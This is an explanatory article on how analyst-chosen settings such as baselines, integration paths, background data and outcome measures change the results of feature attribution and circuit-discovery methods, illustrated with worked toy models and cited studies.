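# Free parameters in attribution methods and how they change interpretability conclusions

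## What an attribution divides up, and which choices the analyst makes

Attribution methods divide a machine-learning model's output, or a change in that output, among the inputs or model components that produced it. The inputs may be, for example, the pixels of a scan or the words of a prompt, and the components may be layers or single neurons. The attribution is the set of scores for how much each one contributed. People use these scores to check whether a classifier relies on something sensible, and researchers use them to work out which parts of a network carry out a task.

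Every attribution method needs settings from the analyst, so the model alone does not determine the scores. A free parameter is a setting that neither the model nor the method's definition fixes, and a specification is one complete set of choices. Methods that look interchangeable can give very different results. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features.

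### A model with two inputs

The difficulty appears even in a model small enough to work by hand. Let $f = 2a + b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, so the output is 5. How much of the 5 came from $a$, and how much from $b$?

The analyst needs a baseline, which is a reference input to compare the actual input with. For a linear model, the share of each input is its weight times its difference from its baseline value: $2(a - a')$ for the first and $(b - b')$ for the second, where the primes mark baseline values. These shares depend on the baseline, so four baselines give four attributions.

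| Baseline $(a', b')$ | Output at baseline | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

In every row, the shares add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is called completeness. The shares are exact and the whole model is known, but $b$ contributed more than $a$ with baseline (0, 0) and less with baseline (0, 2). Both results are correct, because $b$ is 3 away from 0 and only 1 away from 2.

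Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, −1) only increases $b$'s share. Moving it to (0, 2) instead swaps the ranking, and moving it to (0, 4) makes $b$'s share negative. A reversal is a change of setting that alters the sign, the ranking or the stated conclusion, not only the size of an effect. Whether one has occurred therefore depends partly on what the analyst claimed. The claim "$a$ pushed the output up" holds in all four rows of the table, but "$b$ mattered more than $a$" holds in only two.

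The choice of reference also matters in business reporting. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), which describes a way to attribute changes in company metrics, notes that the reference determines which question the attribution answers. Its examples are month-on-month and year-on-year comparisons. A retailer could easily find that one product line explains the change since last month and another explains the change since last year.

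Analysts often use a baseline without choosing one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which tests attribution methods on a neural network that forecasts a chaotic three-variable system, distinguishes methods with an explicit baseline from those with an implicit one. Multiplying each input by its gradient (the rate at which the output changes with that input) is an implicit-baseline method. For $f = 2a + b$ at $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, it gives attributions of 2 and 3, the same as with an explicit baseline of zero. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses zero by default, on the ground that people typically consider it neutral. But the meaning of an all-zero input depends on the model. In Higgs and colleagues' network it is the average state of the system, because they subtracted the mean from each variable before training, while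 in many image models it is a black picture.

### What there is to divide inside a language model

Much of the work on internal components concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads working in parallel move information between token positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream.

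Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the stream after layer $L$ as a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, and each $\text{Attn}_k$ is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

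Much of the evidence on internal components uses the same task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, handles this task. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. They traced most of the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. A circuit is a subset of a model's components or connections that researchers say carries out a task.

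Because the stream is a sum, the logit difference is close to a sum as well:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot h_L$$

where the $u$ vectors are the unembedding's entries for the two names. (A normalisation step rescales the stream first, and the formula holds with that scale fixed.) So each component makes a direct contribution, and the arithmetic is that of $f = 2a + b$ with 157 terms: 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the starting vector. The baseline problem comes along with it. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference on this sentence and 2 on the average sentence. Its share is 3 measured from zero and 1 measured from its average. Wang and colleagues preferred the average when they removed heads, since zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual output as a constant offset.

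Removing a head also changes what the heads after it compute, because later components take the stream as their input. Nothing like this happens in the linear model. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that copy the right name to the output only when the researchers knock out the heads that normally do it. An analyst therefore has to decide whether a component's share covers only its direct contribution or also its effects through later components.

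### The choices in order

For attribution to inputs, Sarpong and Commey reduce the settings to five.

| Choice | What it settles | A method that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of adding features |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a baseline to the input |
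| Path | The route between the two | Integrated gradients again |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs are near enough to use | LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered inputs |
| Conservation rule | Which quantity passes backwards through the layers | Layer-wise relevance propagation, which hands the output score back layer by layer |

The analyst's first choice is usually the reference, or baseline. The next is the path from it to the input, which matters only when inputs interact. Sarpong and Commey use the product $ab$ at the point (1, 1) as an example. A straight path from the baseline (0, 0) gives each input one half. A baseline of (1, 0) gives $b$ everything, because only $b$ changes. A path from (0, 0) that raises $a$ to 1 before changing $b$ also gives $b$ everything, since the product stays at zero until $b$ changes. Methods that replace the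 network with a Taylor polynomial need an expansion centre, the point around which to build the polynomial.

Sarpong and Commey mostly leave out the study of internal mechanisms, and their scheme needs additions to cover it. Two of these additions closely resemble the reference and the value function. To remove a component (ablation), the analyst must supply a replacement value for its output. If that value comes from a run on a second prompt, as in activation patching, the analyst must also write that prompt, usually as a corrupted version of the first. In a prompt that has already mentioned John and Mary, changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" still leaves one name occurring twice, while using three unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues did, removes the repetition.

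The analyst also chooses the outcome measure. Attribution requires a single number to divide, and models seldom produce just one. The forecaster that Higgs and colleagues studied has three outputs. For their summary plots, they computed attributions for each output and added up the absolute values. This discards the sign, which most sharply separated the families of methods in their tests. For a language model, the analyst might use the logit difference between the two names or the probability of "Mary". A head that raises the logits of both names equally does not change the logit difference but increases the probability of "Mary". Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite earlier experiments in which activation patching gave different results under different corruptions and measures.

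The last choice is the lens, which maps an intermediate activation to scores over the vocabulary. Analysts use it to see what the residual stream holds partway through the model. The simplest lens reuses the model's unembedding. A tuned lens first applies a transformation fitted for that layer, and the fitting has its own settings.

Searches for whole circuits involve still more choices. The specification in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) has eight entries: the discovery objective, the ablation operator, the corruption, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant, the random seed and the granularity of the final claim.

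### Three kinds of choice

Some of these settings change the question being answered. With baselines (0, 0) and (0, 2), the analyst measures the contribution of $b$ relative to different starting points, so more computation will not make the two answers converge. Higgs and colleagues similarly concluded from their experiments that the families of methods answer distinct questions and do not approximate one true explanation. Sarpong and Commey go further and call baseline dependence a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as canonical. That seems too lenient, because a doctor who wants to know why a patient's risk score rose since the last visit learns little from a comparison with an all-zero patient, however clearly researchers report it.

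Other settings affect how accurately an attribution is calculated without changing the quantity being calculated. Sarpong and Commey give the one-input function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, with input 1 and baseline 0. The output rises by 0.993, and completeness requires the attributions to sum to that rise, so the only correct attribution for the single input is 0.993. Multiplying the input by its gradient at $x = 1$, where the curve is nearly flat, gives 0.034, which completeness immediately shows is a bad approximation. Averaging the gradient at the midpoints of ten equal intervals between the baseline and the input gives 0.983, and using more points gives a closer result.

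The random seed, the particular first names in the test sentences, and the units of an input should not affect the conclusion. If changing one of them does, the conclusion was too fragile to report. A change of units can look harmless but alter the question without anyone noticing. Suppose $b$ in the linear model is a temperature of 3 degrees Celsius, and an engineer rewrites the model to take Fahrenheit, adjusting the weights so that every output stays the same. A default baseline of zero now means −17.8 degrees Celsius, so the share of $b$ rises from 3 to 20.8.

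The nearest published scheme comes from psychology. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) is written for researchers who use multiverse analysis, which means running every defensible specification and reporting how the conclusion varies. It separates decisions with equivalent options from decisions where some options are better justified, and adds a third type for cases where nobody yet knows which applies. The second type mixes options that estimate a different effect with options that estimate the same effect less precisely. For attribution, these are better kept separate, because more computation only helps with imprecision. The third type is useful for attribution because researchers often cannot say in advance whether two replacement values for a head measure the same thing.

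Pooling all analyses can mislead readers, as Del Giudice and Gangestad show with simulated data. They built in an effect of 0.20 and ran 1,216 analyses, many of which adjusted for a variable that tended to turn the estimate negative. The median estimate was 0.01. A reader could conclude that the finding is fragile, but much of the spread came from analyses that should not have been pooled together.

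### Researcher degrees of freedom

The usual name for this worry, "researcher degrees of freedom", also comes from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used it for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop collecting, which observations to exclude and which variables to control for. They simulated 15,000 samples with no real effect and allowed four common choices: picking between two outcome variables, adding ten observations per group, controlling for gender, and dropping one of three conditions. In 60.7% of the samples, at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level. With real participants and similar freedom, they got the impossible result that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger.

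Simmons and colleagues blamed ambiguity about the right choice and the wish for a significant result, not dishonesty. In about 30 articles on reaction times, they found researchers discarding responses as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, none of which is clearly wrong as a cut-off.

Mahale applies the same idea to circuits in GPT-2 small, using only settings from published implementations. Among the specifications that produced a claim about indirect object identification, the two most common claims were that the behaviour is mainly in the early layers (41.1%) and that it is mainly in the late layers (28.5%). The choice of specification can therefore reverse the stated conclusion, though this was shown on only one model and one task.

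The parallel with psychology is imperfect because Simmons and colleagues simulated data with no true effect, so they knew that every positive finding was false. Nobody has an independent answer for where GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, and two specifications that use different outcome measures may each be right about a different question. But a reader who sees only "the early layers do it" does not know which question was asked, and so cannot tell whether the analysts disagree about the model or measured different things.

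## Choosing the baseline and path in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients on the way from a baseline to the input, is a widely used attribution method for neural networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input $i$ as

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

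Here $f$ is the output to explain, such as an image classifier's score for "goldfinch", $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline. The value $\alpha$ sets the blend of $x'$ and $x$. With a black image as baseline, $\alpha = 0.3$ gives the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The integral averages the gradients at all blends from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$. Multiplying feature $i$'s average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the feature's change from baseline to input, gives its attribution.

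A network's output often levels off long before the blend reaches the input, like the curve $1 - e^{-5x}$ in the previous section. The averaging matters because the gradient at the input alone is then misleading. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots this for the image classifier Inception V4, whose score for the correct class rose quickly at small values of $\alpha$ and then barely changed.

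Completeness takes two lines to prove:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha = \sum_i \text{IG}_i(x)$$

The top line is the chain rule, and the bottom line integrates it from 0 to 1. The proof holds for any $x'$, so the scores add up correctly for every baseline, and completeness gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another.

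### Three baselines with the same output

The function $f = ab$ outputs 6 at the input (3, 2). The gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is $a$. On a straight path from the baseline to the input, each variable's average is the midpoint between its starting and final values. With a baseline of (0, 0), for example, $a$ increases by 3 and $b$ averages 1, so the attribution to $a$ is 3.

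| Baseline $(a', b')$ | Output at baseline | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 6 |

Depending on the baseline, $a$ and $b$ get equal attributions, $b$ gets twice as much as $a$, or $a$ gets three times as much as $b$. The total is always 6, so it can't alert a reader to a change of baseline, as it might have in the linear model of the previous section, where the total changed too.

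Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to check that the baseline has a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the model's output. All three baselines pass that check. They also wanted the baseline to carry no signal, because an input that does carry signal can still score near zero. For example, a slightly altered picture of a microscope can have a zero score for "elephant". If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope.

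The ranking therefore depends on which value of each input means "no signal", and we can't determine that from the model alone. If $a$ is a quantity and $b$ a unit price, (0, 0) is a natural baseline. If $a$ is a multiplier applied to a price, its neutral value is 1, so (1, 0) makes more sense.

### What counts as absent

For images and text, analysts have tried many stand-ins for missing information.

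| Baseline | What stands for absence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | No light anywhere | Black pixels score zero, even when they make up the object |
| White image | Full brightness everywhere | White pixels score zero |
| Blurred copy of the input | The same scene without fine detail | Smooth areas score little, because blurring hardly changes them |
| Uniform noise | A random value for each pixel | Pixels that happen to match the noise score little |
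| Mean of the training data | The typical value of each input | Typical values score zero, and the mean may resemble no real example |
| Training samples | Other real examples | The scores depend on which examples the analyst draws |
| Zero embedding, for text | A vector of zeros in place of each word | No word has this vector |
| Padding token, for text | The filler that software adds to short texts | Many models mask padding, so training may never have adjusted its vector |

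Black pixels receive zero attribution under a black baseline because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, whatever the gradient. In an example from Sturmfels and colleagues, the attributions for an image of a killer whale left out the whale's black parts. The baseline uses black to represent missing features, so the whale's black skin gets no credit even though it is present in the photograph. In medical records, a zero baseline likewise gives no importance to a blood sugar reading of zero, although that level would be fatal.

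One fix is to set each pixel's baseline value to whichever end of the brightness range is farther from the pixel's own value. Every pixel then differs from its baseline, but the baseline image becomes a crude negative of the photograph and contains much of the information it was meant to remove.

Baselines can also be unlike anything in the training data. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that black images and uniform noise are both statistical outliers for most image classifiers. They doubt that any single baseline can both suit all inputs and stay close to the data.

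For text, Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero embedding as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. By that reasoning, a vector of length zero represents the least important input possible, even though it corresponds to no word. In their baseline for a translation model, they set every token's embedding to zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

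The black image is still used as a baseline, for example in *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains the concepts that vision models use. Other researchers now use more than one baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), which studies networks that detect depression from recordings of brain activity, uses both a zero signal and random noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The zero signal removes everything, while the noise keeps a recording's general statistics but destroys its patterns over time, so the noise is better for testing whether those patterns matter.

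Experiments have not shown any one baseline to be best. Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, replaced the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how fast the class score fell. Baselines drawn from training images or uniform noise beat most others. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test removed pixels by blurring them. When they removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines performed similarly, and only slightly better than random scores.

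Goh and colleagues ran a similar test on the first 1,000 validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, replacing the top-scoring regions with uniform noise. For one network, the black baseline scored 23.63 and a single noise baseline scored 21.51, where lower is better. This result favours noise, but the test removed pixels using the same kind of noise that the noise baseline used to represent absence. There was a similar overlap between the blurred baseline and its test.

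### A baseline that depends on the encoding

In Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, an attribution changes although nothing about the model's behaviour does. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for the background to 1 for ink. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0. They changed only the first layer's constant terms, which cancelled the shift:

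$$w \cdot (x + m) + (c - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + c$$

Here $m$ is the shift, $w$ the weights and $c$ the original constant. Both networks had 98.3% accuracy, and their outputs and gradients were identical for every image.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" compares two networks that produce the same outputs, although the second receives images with a constant added to every pixel and has its biases adjusted to cancel the shift. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline produced different maps for the two networks. When the baseline was instead set to the smallest pixel value in each network's input data, the maps were the same.

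This happens because the formula gives zero attribution to any pixel that equals the baseline. In the original encoding, zero means background, so only ink can receive attribution. The shifted encoding uses zero for full ink, so the attribution goes to the background instead. A zero baseline therefore compares the digit with an empty page in one network and with a solid block of ink in the other, which reverses the conclusion about which pixels mattered.

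The smallest-value rule can fail. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the checkerboard appeared in the attributions for every integrated-gradients baseline they tried. They could choose any pattern, and used a hand-drawn cat for the method that multiplies the input by its gradient.

The two analyses used different baselines, so their disagreement is not a fault in integrated gradients. If the analyst applies the same shift to the baseline as to the input, $x - x'$ stays the same, every blend corresponds to the same picture, and the scores agree exactly. This also works for the checkerboard. Analysts should therefore specify a baseline as a picture or a record in its original units and pass it through the same preprocessing as the data. This only prevents accidental differences caused by encoding, and analysts still have to choose between an empty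 page and a block of ink as the baseline.

### One prediction and four questions about the climate

Researchers can also change the baseline deliberately. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a small network on 70 simulations of the Earth's climate from 1850 to 2100. The input is a map of one year's surface temperatures at 10,512 points. The output is the global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations, which filters out natural fluctuations such as El Niño. The network's average error on ten further simulations was about 0.07°C.

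They then explained one prediction, 15.4°C for the year 2022 in one simulation, with four baselines.

| Baseline map | Network's output | Total to divide | Regions that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0°C | 15.4 | The band from 55°S to 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
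| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3 | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With a zero baseline, the attribution explains why the Earth is above freezing, mostly by the heat of the tropics and subtropics. With an 1850–1880 baseline, it explains how the network distinguishes 2022 from the cooler pre-industrial climate. Many tropical regions then drop out, and the Himalayas become important. The default baseline of zero would therefore give a climate scientist studying warming the wrong map.

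Some of the findings are also stable across baselines. The baselines from the 1800s and from the end of this century give scores with opposite signs, because 2022 is warmer than the first period and cooler than the second. But both highlight mostly the same regions, and both give little credit to the high latitudes, where local warming is strong. The claim that the network detects warming mainly outside the polar regions therefore holds for both baselines.

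Mamalakis and colleagues repeated the analysis with Deep SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and the two methods gave almost identical maps for any given baseline. The baseline mattered far more than the method here. They attribute the agreement partly to the simple network and nearly linear task, so other networks may behave differently. The maps also cover only a single year.

They also argue that classification needs only one uninformative baseline, because the classes already supply the contrast. This is less convincing, since the classes don't settle whether to compare a whale with a black image or a blurred one, and that choice determines whether the whale's black skin can receive any credit.

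### Averaging over many baselines

A common response is to stop relying on one baseline and average over many. Expected gradients does this by drawing baselines from a distribution $D$, often the training data:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

In practice, the analyst draws a training example and a random $\alpha$, computes the term in brackets, repeats this many times and takes the mean.

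There is a good case for averaging over baselines drawn from the training data. Training examples are real inputs, unlike a black image or a vector of zeros. A pixel that matches one baseline will usually differ from others, so it can still receive credit. Sturmfels and colleagues found the resulting maps reasonable, but asked whether choosing a distribution had "simply postponed the problem".

The product example suggests that the ranking of features depends on the choice of $D$. Suppose $D$ contains only the baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each is equally likely, $a$ scores 3.25 and $b$ scores 2.75. If (1, 0) is three times as likely, $a$ scores 2.625 and $b$ scores 3.375. The ranking switches once (1, 0) makes up more than 60% of the draws. Taking more samples doesn't help choose between a 50% share and a 75% share.

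For a linear model, the expected-gradients score is the weight times $x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i]$, which is the same score a single baseline at the mean of $D$ would give. Averaging over uniform noise therefore gives mid-grey pixels zero attribution, just as a black baseline does for black pixels. Real networks are not linear, so averaging their attributions over many baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline.

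The choice of baseline distribution often affects the conclusions. A hospital could compare a patient with all its patients or only with healthy ones. If most of its patients are old, age will contribute little to an old patient's risk score in the first comparison but may contribute a lot in the second. An analyst who samples baselines from the training data leaves this choice to whoever collected the data.

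Averaging over baselines also has faults. According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), expected gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. It also needs more samples to satisfy completeness, since it must average over baselines as well as along paths. The gain from averaging may also be small. With Goh and colleagues' noise baselines, using five draws instead of one made the maps smoother but barely changed the score on their removal test, from 21.51 to 21.54.

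### The path and the number of steps

After fixing the baseline, the analyst still has to choose a path from it to the input. For $f = ab$ with baseline (0, 0), changing one input before the other gives all the credit to the input that changes last, as the previous section showed.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight path by symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they should receive equal scores. Among methods that use a single path, only integrated gradients guarantees this.

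The uniqueness result for the straight path does not rule out averaging over several paths. For $f = \min(a, b)$ with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), the straight path attributes the whole output of 1 to $a$, because $a$ is the smaller value throughout. Averaging over the two paths that raise one input at a time, as Shapley values do, gives each input one half. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes preferring one answer to the other as "somewhat subjective". Whether a path is straight also depends on the scale used for the inputs, since a path that is straight in brightness is curved in the logarithm of brightness.

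Other paths are designed to avoid regions where the gradients are noisy. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) adapts the path to the model and changes the least important pixels first. In the paper's flower pot example, this left less noise outside the object. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a path that adds coarse structure before fine detail, and compares it with the other two on 500 ImageNet images, using scores where higher is better.

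| Path | Black baseline | Mean-colour baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (integrated gradients) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral path scores highest with the black and blurred baselines, but the guided path scores highest with the mean colour. The straight path scores lowest with the black and mean-colour baselines but higher than the guided path with the blurred one. Its score nearly doubles when the baseline changes from black to blurred, which is a bigger change than switching from the straight to the guided path produces with any of the three baselines. A study that tested new paths only with a black baseline would understate how well the straight path can perform.

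The number of steps affects only how accurately the sum approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues evaluate the gradient at the end of each of $m$ equal steps. For $f = ab$ from (0, 0), this gives both inputs a score of $3(m+1)/m$. With 10 steps the total is 6.6 instead of 6, with 20 it is 6.3, and with 300 it is 6.02. The error is the same for both inputs, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but in a network it can differ between inputs and change the ranking.

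*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and it used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model whose output was highly nonlinear. Later work uses similar numbers, with 100 steps in the EEG comparison and 50 to 300 in *OPTIMUS-Prime*. If the scores miss completeness by much, the analyst should use more steps. Scores can pass this check and still be inaccurate, because errors in the scores of different inputs can cancel, so the analyst should also double the number of steps and see whether the scores change.

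### Taking the baseline from the model

More recent proposals use the model's own predictions to find a neutral baseline. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a two-class classifier. The baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5. It should also be within the range of the data and be the boundary point closest to the input, because a path from a distant point can cross the boundary several times and mix gradients from unrelated parts of the boundary.

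This conflicts with the older advice about near-zero scores. If a network outputs the probability of a disease, a score near zero means the network is confident the patient is healthy, while 0.5 means it is undecided. A doctor might reasonably want to compare a patient's score with either one.

Their search procedure starts at the input and repeatedly moves towards a random example of the class that the network currently considers less likely. The moves get smaller as the probability approaches 0.5. The analyst collects many boundary points this way and picks the nearest. They tested the procedure on four synthetic datasets, where their networks were 97.9% to 99.5% accurate. In the two datasets with two features, the points lay on the boundary that an exact method computed. Baselines near the input gave only positive scores, whereas distant ones gave both positive and negative scores.

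Morasso and colleagues take the positive scores as a sign of reliability, but geometry alone can produce them. Return to $f = 2a + b$ at (1, 3), and let the boundary be where $f = 0$. The closest boundary point is (−1, 2), so $a$ scores 4 and $b$ scores 1. With the baseline (0, 0), which is also on the boundary, the scores were 2 and 3, so the rule reverses the ranking. For any linear model, the nearest boundary point lies in the direction of the weights, and each score is proportional to the square of its weight. All scores are then positive, and their proportions are the same for every input, so they describe the model and say nothing about the particular case. (To recover the direction of each feature's effect, they recommend looking separately at the averaged gradient and the distance travelled.)

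"Closest" also depends on the units. Converting $b$ from Celsius to Fahrenheit, as before, changes the scores from 4 and 1 to about 4.64 and 0.36. Following the guidelines therefore means choosing a distance measure instead of a baseline. The paper also acknowledges that all the data were synthetic and that integrated gradients was the only attribution method tested. Another limit is that a regression model like the climate network has no decision boundary to search.

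Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define the neutral reference as a prediction that gives every class equal probability, which is the prediction with the highest entropy. They take the square root of each probability, which places every prediction on a sphere, and follow the shortest arc from the model's actual prediction to the uniform one. They mark waypoints along this arc and change the image in small steps so that the model's predictions follow them. Adding up the gradients along this series of images gives the attribution. The analyst does not pick a baseline image, because the procedure itself produces the image at the end of the path.

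They compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six image classifiers, using up to 1,001 ImageNet images. One of their measures starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in order of importance. A method does well if the model's confidence recovers quickly and in proportion to the scores of the restored pixels. FRInGe had the best average on this measure for five of the six classifiers. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for integrated gradients. On a simpler measure that uses only the order of the pixels, integrated gradients along a blurring path scored 0.563, against 0.492 for FRInGe. They suggest that the blurring path may have benefited because the test also used blurring.

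The neutral reference probably does not account for the improvement. FRInGe also includes two terms that favour smooth images and smooth changes, and without them its score on ResNet-18 fell to 0.399, below that of ordinary integrated gradients. These terms reflect an assumption about images, and Martino and Tschiatschek say that other kinds of data would need different terms.

The procedure also introduces six main settings, including the strength of the smoothing and the largest change to the image allowed per step. These were tuned separately for each classifier on some of the same images used for evaluation. The results were most sensitive to the step limit and the smoothing. The image does not always reach the uniform prediction, and on ResNet-50 the sum of the scores differed from the actual change in output by an average of 42%, compared with the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues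 aimed for. The procedure takes between 4.7 and 22.3 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps.

Even a perfect version would leave a choice of image, because many images can produce a uniform prediction, just as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all give $ab = 0$. The smoothing and step limits help determine which of those images the procedure finds. Martino and Tschiatschek note that an analyst could also replace the uniform prediction with a tie between two chosen classes, which would suit a doctor who has narrowed the diagnosis to two diseases and wants to know what separates them.

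## Choosing the background data in Shapley values

Integrated gradients needs a model with gradients, which rules out decision trees. Shapley values need only the model's outputs, so they work on any model. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. For a model, the features are the players and the output is the earnings. The analyst adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over every possible order:

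$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $S$ is a subset without feature $i$. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ count as known.

Shapley proved that this is the only division with certain reasonable properties, such as giving nothing to a player who never adds anything. People often cite the proof as a reason to trust the scores. However, *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that the proof starts from a given $v$, and a model doesn't come with one. A model trained on ten features needs ten numbers to produce an output, so the analyst has to decide what to feed it when only three are known.

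### Three ways to leave a feature out

| Value function | Definition of $v(S)$ | What fills in the unknown features |
|---|---|---|
| Single reference | $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ | The values in one baseline $x'$ |
| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[f(x_S, z_{\bar S})]$ | Values from rows of background data $D$, whatever the known features are |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}\,[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | Values that occur together with the known ones |

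Suppose a model uses height and weight, and we know only that a person is two metres tall. Then $S$ contains height, and $\bar S$, the features outside $S$, contains weight. A single reference might fill in 70 kg. The marginal rule fills in the weights of random people in the background data, including very short people. The conditional rule uses only the weights of people who are two metres tall.

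The marginal rule averages the single-reference scores over many baselines, much as expected gradients does for integrated gradients. The marginal and conditional rules give the same Shapley values when the features are independent, but Sarpong and Commey note that the values otherwise differ. Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional rule "observational" or "on-manifold".

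### A feature and its copy

Let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it does not use feature 2. In the data, feature 2 always equals feature 1, and both are 1 or −1 equally often, so each has a mean of 0. We want to explain the model's output when both features are 1.

| Known features | $v$ under the marginal rule | $v$ under the conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
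| Feature 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

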